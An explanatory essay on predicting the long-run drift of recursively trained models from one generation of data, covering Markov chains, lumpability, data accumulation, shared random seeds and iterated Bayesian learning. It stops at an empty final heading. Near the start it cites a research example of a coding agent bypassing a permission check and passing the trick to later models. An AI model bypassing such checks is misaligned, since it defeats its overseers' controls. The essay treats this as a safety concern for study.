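# Predicting the long-run drift of recursively trained models from one generation of measurements

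## The question and the mathematics it needs

Recursive training means training a machine-learning model on the output of an earlier model, then training another on that model's output, and so on. Each round is called a generation. The change within one generation is often small, but it can compound, because a slight preference for short sentences or a slight loss of rare words passes into the next model's training data. A developer who has measured the change over one generation usually wants to know what the model will be like after fifty. Training and evaluating all fifty would answer the question, but calculating the answer from the generation already measured takes less work. That calculation works under some conditions and fails badly under others.

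The question matters most to people who build self-improvement loops, in which an AI system helps to produce its own successor. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. The failure ends with the task if the agent keeps nothing from it, but if the agent stores the trick as a reusable skill and scores well with it, a later model trained on that work may inherit the shortcut. A reviewer who looks at each update separately could approve every one and still end up with a system that nobody would have approved at the outset. Gong and colleagues therefore evaluate the trajectory across many updates as well as the individual updates. They also caution that a model can lose variety or skill over the generations without breaching any safety constraint, so predicted drift does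 not necessarily mean harm.

### Two kinds of loop

In a fixed-model chain, an unchanged model repeatedly processes its own previous output, as when someone asks a chatbot to paraphrase a paragraph, then to paraphrase the result, and so on. In a retraining loop, each generation's model trains on data that earlier models produced, so the model changes along with the text.

Fixed-model chains are easier to forecast, because the model assigns the same probabilities to the same input in generation 40 as in generation 1. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) makes this exact. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window (the most text it can process at once), so the number of possible inputs is finite, and each input fixes the probabilities of the next token (a word or word fragment). In principle, one could list all these probabilities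 in a table and compute the long run from it. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 10 to the power 9,632. That is far too large to use, so any practical forecast has to work with a much coarser description of the text.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines one type of retraining loop, in which the current model generates a corpus and further training on that corpus turns it into the next model. Further training alters a model whatever the data, so the paper adds a control lineage. The control starts from the same model and uses the same training procedure and amount of text, but each generation trains on a fresh slice of real text. Without this control, a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of the synthetic data from changes that any training would have caused.

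*SIGMA* (2026) also distinguishes loops that restart from the same base model every generation from loops in which each model inherits the previous model's weights. With a restart, earlier generations affect the next only through the data. When weights are inherited, they carry some of that influence too, and a forecaster who tracks only the data may miss it.

### Where the training data come from

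Retraining loops also differ in what happens to the old data. The developer can replace it, so that each model trains only on its predecessor's output, or accumulate it, keeping the original human data and every later batch of output in one growing pool. A third option is to mix in new human data at each generation. Names for these loops vary between papers. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* distinguishes a fully synthetic loop, a synthetic augmentation loop with a fixed set of real data, and a fresh data loop, while *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) describes full synthetic, balanced, incremental and expanding "data cycles".

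The choice between replacing and accumulating data changes the outcome even in the standard toy case, which fits a bell curve to n data points, draws n new points from the fitted curve, and fits again. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the known results. Under replacement, the variance goes to zero with probability one, and the curve narrows toward a single point. Under accumulation, the expected variance levels off at a fixed fraction of the original, equal to sin(π/√n) divided by π/√n, which is about 84% with 10 points per generation and about 99% with 200. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that prediction error similarly keeps growing when data are replaced but soon reaches a plateau when they accumulate.

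Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a loop that adds a human batch and a synthetic batch to the pool at every generation. Under fairly mild assumptions, the new human data can not only halt the decline but also make the models converge to the distribution behind the human data. Convergence is slower when the human-data share, the fraction of each generation's training data that comes from people, is small. If the human data keep the same bias throughout, the models converge to the biased distribution.

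Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that replacement poorly describes how leading laboratories work, since their datasets grow and nobody deletes everything between models. That seems a fair objection to treating the replacement results as forecasts, though they remain useful as an extreme case. But accumulation does not always preserve variance. When Qiao and colleagues add a filter that keeps only the samples closest to a preferred target, the variance goes to zero even with all the old data still in the pool. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the data is filtered as well as whether it is replaced or accumulated.

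### A two-state example

The state is the description of the model or text that one tracks from generation to generation. Suppose there are only two: in state A the model answers a certain question with a caveat, and in state B it leaves the caveat out. A loop in A moves to B with probability 0.02 per generation, and a loop in B moves back with probability 0.005. If the next state depends only on the present one, the process is a Markov chain, and the transition matrix is the table of probabilities for a single generation:

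| | Next in A | Next in B |
|---|---|---|
| Now in A | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Now in B | 0.005 | 0.995 |

Write p for 0.02, q for 0.005, and b(t) for the probability that the loop is in B after t generations. A loop can be in B next time because it was there and stayed, or because it was in A and moved, so

b(t+1) = (1 − q) b(t) + p (1 − b(t)) = p + (1 − p − q) b(t).

The stationary distribution is the spread over states that one more generation leaves unchanged. Setting b(t+1) equal to b(t) gives b = p/(p + q) = 0.02/0.025 = 0.8, so 80% in B and 20% in A. Subtracting this value from both sides of the equation gives

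b(t+1) − 0.8 = 0.975 × (b(t) − 0.8).

Each generation therefore multiplies the distance from the limit by 0.975. This number, 1 − p − q, is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix scales a particular pattern without changing its shape. The largest eigenvalue of a transition matrix is always 1, and it belongs to the stationary distribution. The spectral gap is one minus the size of the second eigenvalue, here 0.025, and it determines how fast the influence of the starting point fades. The distance to the limit halves every ln 2 / −ln 0.975 generations, or about 27. Levin and Peres do the same calculation in *Markov Chains and Mixing Times* for a frog that hops between two lily pads.

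For a loop that starts in A, the formula becomes b(t) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.975ᵗ). This gives 2% after one generation, 18% after ten, 57% after fifty and 74% after a hundred. A developer who called the loop stable because of the 2% would greatly underestimate the later drift. One who multiplied the 2% by fifty would expect every loop to be in B after fifty generations, when the formula gives 57%.

A single loop keeps switching between A and B forever. It stays in A for an average of 50 generations (1/p) and in B for an average of 200 (1/q), and this four-to-one ratio gives the 80%. If a thousand such loops ran at once, about 800 of them would be in B at any late generation, although which loops these are would keep changing.

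An attractor is a state or set of states that the loop moves toward from many starting points, and B is one in this loose sense. An absorbing state is stricter, because the loop can never leave it. B would be absorbing if q were zero. The bell curve under replacement approaches a similar state, in which it has no width. A curve with no width can generate only copies of one point, and refitting to those copies cannot restore the width.

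### When there is only one long run

A finite Markov chain approaches a single limit from every starting point if it is what Levin and Peres call irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that the loop can get from any state to any other, perhaps over several generations. Aperiodic means that the loop is not locked into a fixed cycle.

The two-state example shows what goes wrong without these conditions. If p and q are both zero, every loop stays in its starting state, so its long-run state depends entirely on where it began. If both are one, the loop switches states every generation. An even split is stationary, but a loop that starts in A never approaches it, because it is always in B after an odd number of generations and in A after an even number. The second eigenvalue is −1, so its absolute value is 1 and the spectral gap is zero.

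Irreducibility is a slightly stronger condition than a unique limit requires. If state A can move to state B and B is absorbing, no loop gets from B to A, but every loop eventually ends in B. If there are two or more absorbing states, or two separate groups of states that the loop cannot leave, the outcome depends on the starting state and sometimes on chance, and no single stationary distribution describes it.

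This also assumes that the same transition matrix applies at every generation. A fixed-model chain meets that assumption if its instructions and settings stay the same. A retraining loop may not, most clearly when each new batch is added to the earlier data. If every batch is the same size, the newest one makes up half of the pool at generation 1 and about 2% at generation 50, so an equally skewed batch shifts the later model far less.

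In the accumulating loops of Wang and colleagues and of Qiao and colleagues, the guaranteed decline follows a power of the generation number, not a constant factor per generation. For instance, a quantity that falls as one over the square root of t halves between generations 10 and 40, but does not halve again until generation 160. It has no constant half-life, so a half-life computed from an early generation would predict that the loop settles much sooner than it does.

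### Direction, end state and time

"Where is this loop going?" can be a request for any of three forecasts, and they need different evidence.

The direction of drift is the easiest to determine. In the example, the expected change in B's share over one generation is 0.02 − 0.025b, so the share tends to grow when it is below 80% and shrink when it is above. One generation started from A shows drift toward B, but this result applies only to loops near A. Under the same matrix, a population with 95% of its loops in B would drift toward A.

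The end state depends on the ratio of p to q, but a run started from A contains no information about q. A larger sample from A would reduce sampling error but would still provide no information about q. The table below keeps p at 0.02 and varies q, the probability of moving back.

| Probability of moving back (q) | In B after 1 generation | In B after 50 | In B in the long run | Half-life in generations |
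|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 64% | 100% | 34 |
| 0.005 | 2% | 57% | 80% | 27 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 44% | 50% | 17 |
| 0.08 | 2% | 20% | 20% | 7 |

The first measurement is the same in every row, so the developer also has to start some runs in B to tell the rows apart. This still takes only one generation. One generation of measurements is enough to predict the end state only if it covers every state that matters.

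Part of the disagreement over model collapse, the usual name for the decay of recursively trained models, comes from confusing the direction of change with the end state. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of the term in 28 papers. They describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, because the error had risen. Another group accepted the data but concluded that the loop had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

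In the two-state chain, the time to reach the end state depends on the sum of p and q, while the end state itself depends on their ratio. If both probabilities are ten times smaller, the limit is still 80% in B, but the half-life rises from 27 generations to about 277.

Zekri and colleagues found a far wider spread of convergence times in a tiny language model whose only tokens are 0 and 1. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its output is, and counted each token as one step. The chain reached its stationary distribution in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, the chain had still not converged after a million steps, although the theory guarantees a unique stationary distribution there too. For a loop that slow, the state after fifty generations depends mostly on the starting state.

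## Choosing what to measure and what counts as one generation

The two-state example specified in advance what to track, namely whether an answer had a caveat. In a real loop, the forecaster has to choose what to track, and a poor choice can hide the drift. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator for six generations on real pictures of clothing mixed with perturbed copies of its own output. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, so a forecaster who counted only bags could have missed that typical-looking bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

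*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a similar problem with text. One retrained language model wrote jumbled words by generation 2 and strings of brackets and punctuation by generation 3. The share of unique four-word sequences, a common measure of variety, did not reveal this failure because nearly all the sequences were still unique.

The state therefore has to include whatever the developer cares about. Computing the long run from it takes two further conditions.

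### The two Markov conditions

One condition is that there is no hidden memory. Once the forecaster knows the present state, knowing the earlier ones does not improve the prediction of the next. The other condition is a constant rule, meaning that the same transition matrix P applies at every generation. In symbols, for every generation t,

Pr(state j at t+1 | state i at t, and all earlier states) = P(i, j).

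*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed-model chain that meets both conditions. Each call to the model receives only a prompt template and the sentence the previous call produced. The model, template and sampling settings stay the same. If each call also received the conversation so far, the latest sentence would no longer be enough to predict the next one.

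Whether there is hidden memory depends on the chosen state as well as on the loop. In Geng and colleagues' chain, two 20-word sentences may tend to produce sentences of quite different lengths because their wording differs. If a forecaster tracks only length, past lengths then help to predict the next one, because they partly reflect the wording that wasn't tracked.

### A hidden state in a safety forecast

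Suppose a model can be deeply safe, shallowly safe or unsafe. In each generation, a deeply safe model becomes shallowly safe with probability 0.1, and a shallowly safe model becomes unsafe with probability 0.2. Unsafe models stay unsafe. These probabilities are made up, not estimates of how fast real models lose safety under self-distillation (training on their own answers).

If an observer can see all three states, this is an ordinary Markov chain. But suppose the observer's test distinguishes only "safe" from "unsafe", and every model starts out deeply safe.

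| Generation | Deeply safe | Shallowly safe | Unsafe | Chance that a safe model is unsafe one generation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 81% | 17% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 24% | 41% | 8.2% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 77% | 9.5% |

After one generation the observer finds no unsafe models and may conclude that safety is permanent. A larger sample would not help, since no deeply safe model can become unsafe in a single generation. An observer who waits for generation 2 finds that 2% of models are unsafe. Assuming that 2% of the remaining safe models become unsafe in each later generation, this observer expects 32% unsafe models at generation 20. The true figure is 77%, from the formula 1 − 2 × 0.9ᵗ + 0.8ᵗ, where t is the generation number.

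The merged description violates both conditions, even though the underlying probabilities never change. The risk to a "safe" model rises from zero toward 10% per generation as the hidden mix shifts from deep to shallow safety. A simple test for hidden memory is to compare the forecast for generation 2 with a measurement of generation 2. Here, the forecast would be 0% and the measurement 2%.

A finer test that separates the two kinds of safe model would fix this. The developer could then start some runs from deeply safe models and others from shallowly safe ones, and measure both the 0.1 and the 0.2 in one generation. This requires some shallowly safe models to start with, which a developer with a single well-behaved model may not have.

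### When states can be merged

Every practical forecast has to merge states into groups. Kemeny and Snell (1976) show in the textbook *Finite Markov Chains* that the grouped process remains a Markov chain from every starting point if and only if, for any two groups, all states in one have the same total probability of moving into the other. They call a chain that meets this condition lumpable.

In the safety example, the group "safe" fails because its deeply safe members become unsafe with probability 0 and its shallowly safe members with probability 0.2. Grouping "shallowly safe" with "unsafe" passes because both have zero probability of returning to deep safety. The forecaster can then compute from a single generation that 10% of deeply safe models lose that status each generation, that half have lost it after about 6.6 generations, and that 12% still have it at generation 20. The developer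 could therefore forecast the loss of deep safety correctly with a two-way test, provided the test separates deeply safe models from all others.

Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is rainy, nice or snowy. Rainy and snowy days can merge into "bad weather", because a nice day follows either with probability 1/4. Nice and snowy days cannot, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy day with probability 1/4.

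They also show that if a chain with absorbing states is lumpable, all non-absorbing states in a group take the same average time to be absorbed, so unequal times reveal a bad grouping. A deeply safe model takes 15 generations on average to become unsafe and a shallowly safe one takes 5, so the two cannot share a group.

A grouping that fails in general can still work for one starting mix. Kemeny and Snell call this weak lumpability. Suppose a population that is half deeply safe and half shallowly safe loses 10% of its safe models in every generation, and the remaining safe models stay evenly split between the two types. The observer could forecast this population perfectly using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", but the same 10% loss rate would be badly wrong for a new model that was deeply safe.

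*Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property, so a forecaster should not trust a convenient grouping without evidence for it. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, point out that whether this happens depends on which feature of the system is observed. They also prove an inequality that suggests a check. If knowing the detailed state does not help to predict the next merged state once the current merged state is known, then the history of merged states does not help either.

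This check needs only one generation of data. The developer uses a finer test to divide the "safe" models into groups, runs one generation, and compares how often each group becomes unsafe. A clear difference suggests hidden memory but doesn't prove it, because of weak lumpability. No difference is reassuring only about the distinctions the finer test can make.

Geng and colleagues had to merge states when they estimated transition matrices for chains of 500 rephrasings. They gave each sentence that recurred at least five times its own state and put the rest into a single "tail" state, which held between 26% and 38% of the estimated long-run probability. Treating the tail as one state assumes that every sentence in it has the same chance of leading back to each common sentence, which is hard to believe, and they describe the result as an approximation.

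### Changing prompts and alternating models

The constant rule fails when a pipeline changes its instructions between calls. Suppose a pipeline alternates between two prompts. A "shorten" prompt removes a caveat with probability 0.1 and never restores one, and a "check" prompt restores a missing caveat with probability 0.3 and never removes one. A forecaster who measured only the shorten call would conclude that every answer eventually loses its caveat, while one who measured only the check call would conclude that every answer eventually has one.

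Geng and colleagues suggest adding the active prompt to the state. The chain then has four states, such as "caveat present, shorten next", and one rule governs them all. But this enlarged chain alternates between the two prompts forever, so its probabilities need not settle, as with the loop that switched states every generation.

Counting one shorten call followed by one check call as a single generation avoids this. Over the pair, an answer with a caveat loses it with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and an answer without one regains it with probability 0.3. In the long run, 0.07/0.37, or about 19%, of answers lack a caveat after each check call. The share rises to 27% after each shorten call, and the next check call returns it to 19%. Geng and colleagues do the same with round-trip translation, counting the translation out of English and the translation back as one step.

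The same fixes apply when several models take turns, as when Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Either the state must include which model acts next, or one generation must cover a full turn of each model. If the pipeline picks the prompt or model at random each time, with fixed odds that don't depend on the past, the forecaster can average the matrices. For example, choosing between the shorten and check prompts by coin toss would leave 25% of answers without a caveat in the long run.

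A forecaster who knows what the loop carries forward can also remove hidden memory by enlarging the state. In one of Kemeny and Snell's exercises, a process moves among five positions and waits two extra steps whenever it reaches one particular end. A forecaster who knows only that the process is at that end can't tell whether it will move next. Splitting the end position into three states, according to how long the process has waited, makes the process a Markov chain again.

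Accumulated data are harder to handle. Adding the generation number to the state would formally restore a constant rule, but every state would then occur only once, and a measurement at generation 1 would apply to no later generation. It is more useful to write out how the pool changes. If all batches are the same size, then

x(t) = x(t−1) + (y(t) − x(t−1))/(t+1),

where x is the share of the pool without caveats and y is that share in the newest batch. A developer who has measured how the model's output depends on the pool's composition can calculate the rest. The calculation assumes that a pool of 50 batches affects the model in the same way as a pool of two with the same composition, and this may not hold.

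### What a retraining loop carries forward

In principle, many retraining loops are Markov chains if the state includes enough information. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) uses the whole distribution of the training sample as the state. Each new sample combines real data, model output and older samples in fixed proportions. The paper proves that the next state depends only on the current one, by a rule that stays the same in every generation. It also notes that the stationary distribution need not be unique.

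Zhang and colleagues use a much smaller state, the number of training points that fall in a rare region. In their two-dimensional tests, every generation trains a new generator from scratch on 128 points, some real and the rest produced by the previous generator. They prove that multiplying the transition matrices for successive generations gives the exact risk at generation six, even if the counts have hidden memory, provided that each matrix describes the average response at its own generation. Similarly, applying the rates in the last column of the safety table in order reproduces the 77%, but nobody could have determined the later rates from generation 1.

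A practical forecast has to assume that the same response rule holds at every generation. For nine of the ten types of generator that Zhang and colleagues tested, forecasts based on this assumption had average errors of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points in the predicted risk of losing the core of the rare group. For standard DDIM, a diffusion-based generator, the error was 16.4 points. Its rare points spread further from the core with each generation, so the same count meant something different in later generations. Even the accurate forecasts needed some data from later generations, because the researchers took the starting points for their single-generation fits from short pilot chains of up to five rounds.

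Inherited weights add another thing to track. *SIGMA* compares its restarting and inheriting designs on a language model with 125 million parameters, using no human data after the start. Its main score measures how widely the model's answers are spread after a text encoder converts them into lists of numbers. The table gives the change in this score from the original model, and a more negative number means less variety.

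| Generation | Restart from the base model | Inherit the last model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 3 | −89 | −68 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 7 | −145 | −277 |
| 10 | −150 | −589 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

The two designs agree at generation 1 because the latest model is still the base model, so both do the same thing and no measurement of that generation could tell them apart. The restarting loop levels off after about five generations, while the inheriting loop falls much further. Liu and Han found no difference between restarting and inheriting when they tested a 1.6-billion-parameter model, but they stopped at generation 5, before the gap appears in *SIGMA*.

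The two designs define a generation differently and need different states. With restarts, a full description of the training text is enough, but with inheritance the state must also include the weights. By generation 50, a model in the inheriting loop has been through 250 passes over training data, compared with five in the restarting loop. Some of the difference between the designs may therefore come from the amount of training. A control lineage trained on fresh human text, like the one in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, would help measure this effect.

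*SIGMA*'s score would make a poor state by itself. In the inheriting loop, the score was almost the same at generation 9 (−586) and generation 19 (−580), but it was −589 at generation 10 and −1,223 at generation 20. A forecaster who knew only the score would have had no basis for expecting such different outcomes, although this is a single run and chance could account for some of the difference.

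### Random numbers that repeat

A forecast also assumes that each generation draws its samples afresh. Liu and Han show that an ordinary software setting can break this assumption. Text generation relies on random numbers, and a seed is a starting value that makes their sequence repeatable. In vLLM, a program for running language models, if a whole batch of requests shares one seed, every request gets the same random draws at each position in its text. Reusing that seed in the next generation repeats those draws.

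Liu and Han retrained two StableLM models under four seed rules. In each generation, they produced continuations of 4,200 prompts, kept 2,100 of them and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were unique at generation 3. This share started at 0.98 or higher in every run.

| Same seed across the batch | Same seeds every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
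|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the combination of sharing and repetition caused the rapid loss. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number x for every entry in the vocabulary and picks the entry with the highest ratio of probability to x. A small x therefore favours an entry. If an entry has probability p and every request shares its x, it wins in a fraction of requests equal to about

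w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

Averaged over all possible values of x, this comes to exactly p, so the sampling is correct for any single request. But an entry with p = 0.1 that draws x = 0.05 wins in about 64% of the batch. If training closes half the gap between 10% and 64%, the entry's probability rises to 37%. Reusing the same draw raises it to 64% and then 81% over the next two generations. With a new draw each time, the expected change is zero.

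In four of Liu and Han's runs with a repeated, shared seed, a single phrase appeared in at least 99% of the samples by generation 3. The phrase came from the random draws, so another seed would lead to a different phrase. Adding the seed to the state would make the forecast correct in principle. But a seed that never changes splits the chain into separate parts, one for each seed, so the chain's long-run behaviour depends on which seed the developer used.

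Changing the evaluation seed does not undo the damage. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed while sampling from the damaged generation-3 model, the share of unique sequences rose from 0.15 to 0.82, but 46% of the samples still began with the favoured phrase. The effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7, and most of the results come from one run per setting with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

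The problem may have affected published work. Liu and Han examined the data that Kazdan and colleagues released with *Collapse or Thrive* (2025). The paper's sampling script gave one seeded setting to batches of 64 identical prompts. In one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han do not claim that this changes the paper's conclusions.

Requests that share a random seed can produce samples with the same opening words, even before any retraining. Among samples from five base models that had not been trained on generated output, 6% to 9% opened with the same three words as another sample when the batch shared a seed, compared with at most 0.3% when each request had its own seed. Liu and Han address this by computing a separate seed for each request from the run's seed, the generation number and the request's place in the batch.

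## Deriving the long-run outcome from what the learner favours

The forecasts so far have all started from transition probabilities. For some learners, a forecaster can instead work out the end state from what the learner favoured before it saw any data, without running the chain. The idea comes from research on language change, since people learn a language from others who once learned it the same way. Researchers use the term iterated learning for any process in which each learner learns from data that the previous learner produced.

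Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed learners that follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner has a prior, which is how probable it holds each hypothesis to be before it sees data. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These rescaled probabilities are called the posterior. In symbols,

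P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d),

where h is a hypothesis, d is the data and P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

In a retraining loop, the hypothesis would be the trained model and the data would be the text it generates. The prior would cover everything that makes some models easier to reach through training than others. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis.

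### Why sampling leads back to the prior

Suppose each learner samples from its posterior, so that it picks a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 70% seven times out of ten. It then uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. The probability of moving from hypothesis h to hypothesis h′ in one generation is

P(h → h′) = Σ P(h′ | d) P(d | h), summed over all possible data d.

The proof that the prior is a stationary distribution takes four steps:

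1. Suppose the present learner holds each hypothesis h with its prior probability, P(h).
2. The data it produces then have probability Σ P(d | h) P(h), summed over h, which is P(d).
3. The next learner therefore picks h′ with probability Σ P(h′ | d) P(d), summed over d. By Bayes' rule, each term equals P(d | h′) P(h′).
4. P(h′) is the same in every term, and the probabilities P(d | h′) add up to one over all possible data. The sum is therefore P(h′), the prior probability.

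The chain approaches the prior from any starting point if it is irreducible and aperiodic. In a two-language example, Griffiths and Kalish find that this fails only when the languages never agree on anything and speakers never make mistakes. Speakers of one language then cannot produce data that fit the other, so every later learner acquires the first learner's language.

Griffiths and Kalish also point out that this procedure is a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm statisticians already used to draw samples from the joint distribution of several quantities. The algorithm redraws each quantity in turn, given the current values of the others. Here the quantities are the hypothesis and the data, with joint distribution P(d | h) P(h). Each learner draws a hypothesis given the data, then draws new data given the hypothesis. After many rounds, the pairs of hypothesis and data follow the joint distribution,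 so the hypotheses follow the prior.

The result depends on several assumptions. All learners share one prior and produce data in the same way. Each learns only from its immediate predecessor and knows how probable any data would be under each hypothesis. A retraining loop that accumulates old data breaks the assumption that each learner learns only from its immediate predecessor. Filtering the training data changes the probabilities, so it breaks the assumption that the learner knows them, unless the learner allows for the filter.

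### Sampling and maximising with two hypotheses

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, with prior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each learner sees two observations, and each observation matches the previous learner's hypothesis with probability 0.8.

| What the learner sees | Probability if the last learner held A | Probability if the last learner held B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both observations match A | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
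| One matches A, one matches B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Both observations match B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

For learners that sample, the probability of moving from A to B is 0.64 × 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.40 + 0.04 × 0.91, or about 0.19. The same calculation gives about 0.285 for moving from B to A. The long-run share of A is therefore 0.285/(0.285 + 0.19) = 0.6, which equals A's prior probability.

A forecaster usually sees the output and not the hypothesis behind it. In the long run, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the observations match A, which is lower than the 60% prior on A.

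Now suppose each learner always picks the most probable hypothesis. It picks A when both observations match A, and also when they are split, because the prior favours A. It picks B only when both match B. The chosen hypothesis therefore changes from A to B with probability 0.04 and from B to A with probability 0.36, so the long-run share of A is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9.

If the prior for A is only 0.51, the maximiser still chooses A after a split pair, so A's long-run share is still 90%. Every prior between 0.5 and about 0.94 gives the same choices and the same end state. If the prior is 0.49, the maximiser chooses B after a split pair, and A's long-run share drops to 10%. Misjudging the prior by 0.02 shifts the forecast for a sampler by only two percentage points, but it can change the forecast for a maximiser from 90% to 10%.

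Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found this exaggeration in a larger model in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (they published a journal article with the same title in 2007). Their languages assign each of four meanings to one of four word classes, which gives 256 possible languages. Four of these are completely regular, with every meaning in the same class. The prior favours regularity only slightly, giving the four regular languages a combined probability of 2.3%. When maximisers learn from ten examples each, those four languages make up 58% of the long-run distribution, and with three examples each they make up 84%.

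Maximising can also eliminate a language that the prior allows. Griffiths and Kalish simulated a set of languages in which four have a systematic structure and 256 are arbitrary. Each systematic language has an arbitrary twin that matches it word for word, so no data can distinguish the two. When the prior gave the systematic languages 1% in total, samplers still used them occasionally, but maximisers never did, because each one's twin had a slightly higher prior.

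One generation is enough to tell a sampler from a maximiser in the two-hypothesis example. The forecaster gives many copies of the learner a split pair, which favours neither hypothesis. Samplers pick A 60% of the time, which also reveals the prior, while maximisers always pick A. With a real model, the hard part is finding neutral evidence.

### How much data each learner sees

The amount of data affects the two kinds of learner differently. The table keeps the prior at 0.6 and varies the number of observations per generation.

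| Observations per generation | Sampler: long-run share of A | Sampler: half-life in generations | Maximiser: long-run share of A | Maximiser: half-life in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.7 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.1 | 90% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.3 | 87% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 60% | 13 | 84% | 17 |

When each learner sees more data, the sampler's chain takes much longer to reach its end state, but the end state stays the same. More data make it easier to identify the previous learner's hypothesis, so the chain rarely moves to a different one. Griffiths and Kalish likewise found in their simulations that convergence slowed when learners saw more data or made fewer errors.

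The maximiser's end state does depend on the amount of data. With a single observation, the evidence always outweighs a prior of 0.6, so the maximiser copies whatever it sees. The prior then has no effect, and A and B end up equally common, so maximising does not always exaggerate a preference.

A model that trains on a very large sample of its predecessor's output may move toward its prior so slowly that fifty generations make little difference. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) reports that Rafferty and colleagues analysed the convergence time for languages described by a few settings. Such an analysis gives a number of generations only for the hypotheses and data it assumes, so it does not apply directly to a neural network.

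Chazelle and Wang show that a chain of samplers need not approach the prior at all if the amount of data grows. They prove that the following number of observations at generation t is enough to preserve the first hypothesis:

m(t) = (4/D²) ln(n t / (ε p)).

Here n is the number of hypotheses, p is the prior probability of the starting hypothesis, and ε is the acceptable chance that any given learner has lost that hypothesis. D measures how different the starting hypothesis's data are from those of its closest rival. In the two-hypothesis example, D² is 0.36. A chain that starts in B has at least a 90% chance of being in B in every generation if the number of observations grows over time, with 44 being enough at generation 1, 87 at generation 50 and 95 at generation 100. With ten observations in every generation, the same chain would eventually spend 60% of its time in A.

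Here too, the rule changes from one generation to the next. If a developer increases the size of the training set with each model, a forecast based on the prior could therefore be wrong, even if the learner follows Bayes' rule exactly.

### Chains of people

An experiment at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested the theory on 288 psychology students. Each student saw a horizontal bar and guessed the height of a vertical one, then saw the correct height. After 50 trials, the student took a test without feedback, and those answers became the "correct" heights for the next student. The experiment ran 32 chains of nine students. The first student in each chain learned one of four relationships: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

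Earlier experiments had found that people learn rising lines most easily, so the theory predicted that the chains would move toward rising lines. Twenty-eight of the 32 chains did, whatever the first student had learned. Three chains settled on a falling line, and one had not settled after nine generations. Chazelle and Wang cite the experiment as evidence of a hidden bias toward positive correlation.

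Because the prediction came from outside the chains, the result tests the direction of drift, but it is weaker evidence about the exact end state. There were too few chains to tell whether people's prior puts 88% probability on rising lines or whether maximising exaggerates a weaker preference. Nine generations may also have been too few, because falling lines persisted for several generations in some chains.

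People's priors differ, and a chain that mixes different learners need not settle at their average prior. Suppose half of the learners in the two-hypothesis example have the usual prior of 0.6 for A, and the other half have a prior of only 0.01. Every learner samples from its posterior, and the kind of learner that comes next is random. The average prior for A is 30.5%, but A's long-run share is only 21%. The learners with the extreme prior almost ignore the data and return to B, while the moderate ones often follow the data the extreme ones produced.

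Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in three simulation studies for *When extremists win*. The learners with the most extreme biases pulled the whole chain toward themselves. Smith's (2025) encyclopedia entry, *Iterated Learning*, still lists the behaviour of mixed communities as an open question and says that outcomes exactly mirror priors only "in some restricted cases". Mixed chains also arise among language models, for example when two companies' models take turns rewriting a text. Averaging the two models' preferences would then give a poor forecast.

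### Amplified biases in language models

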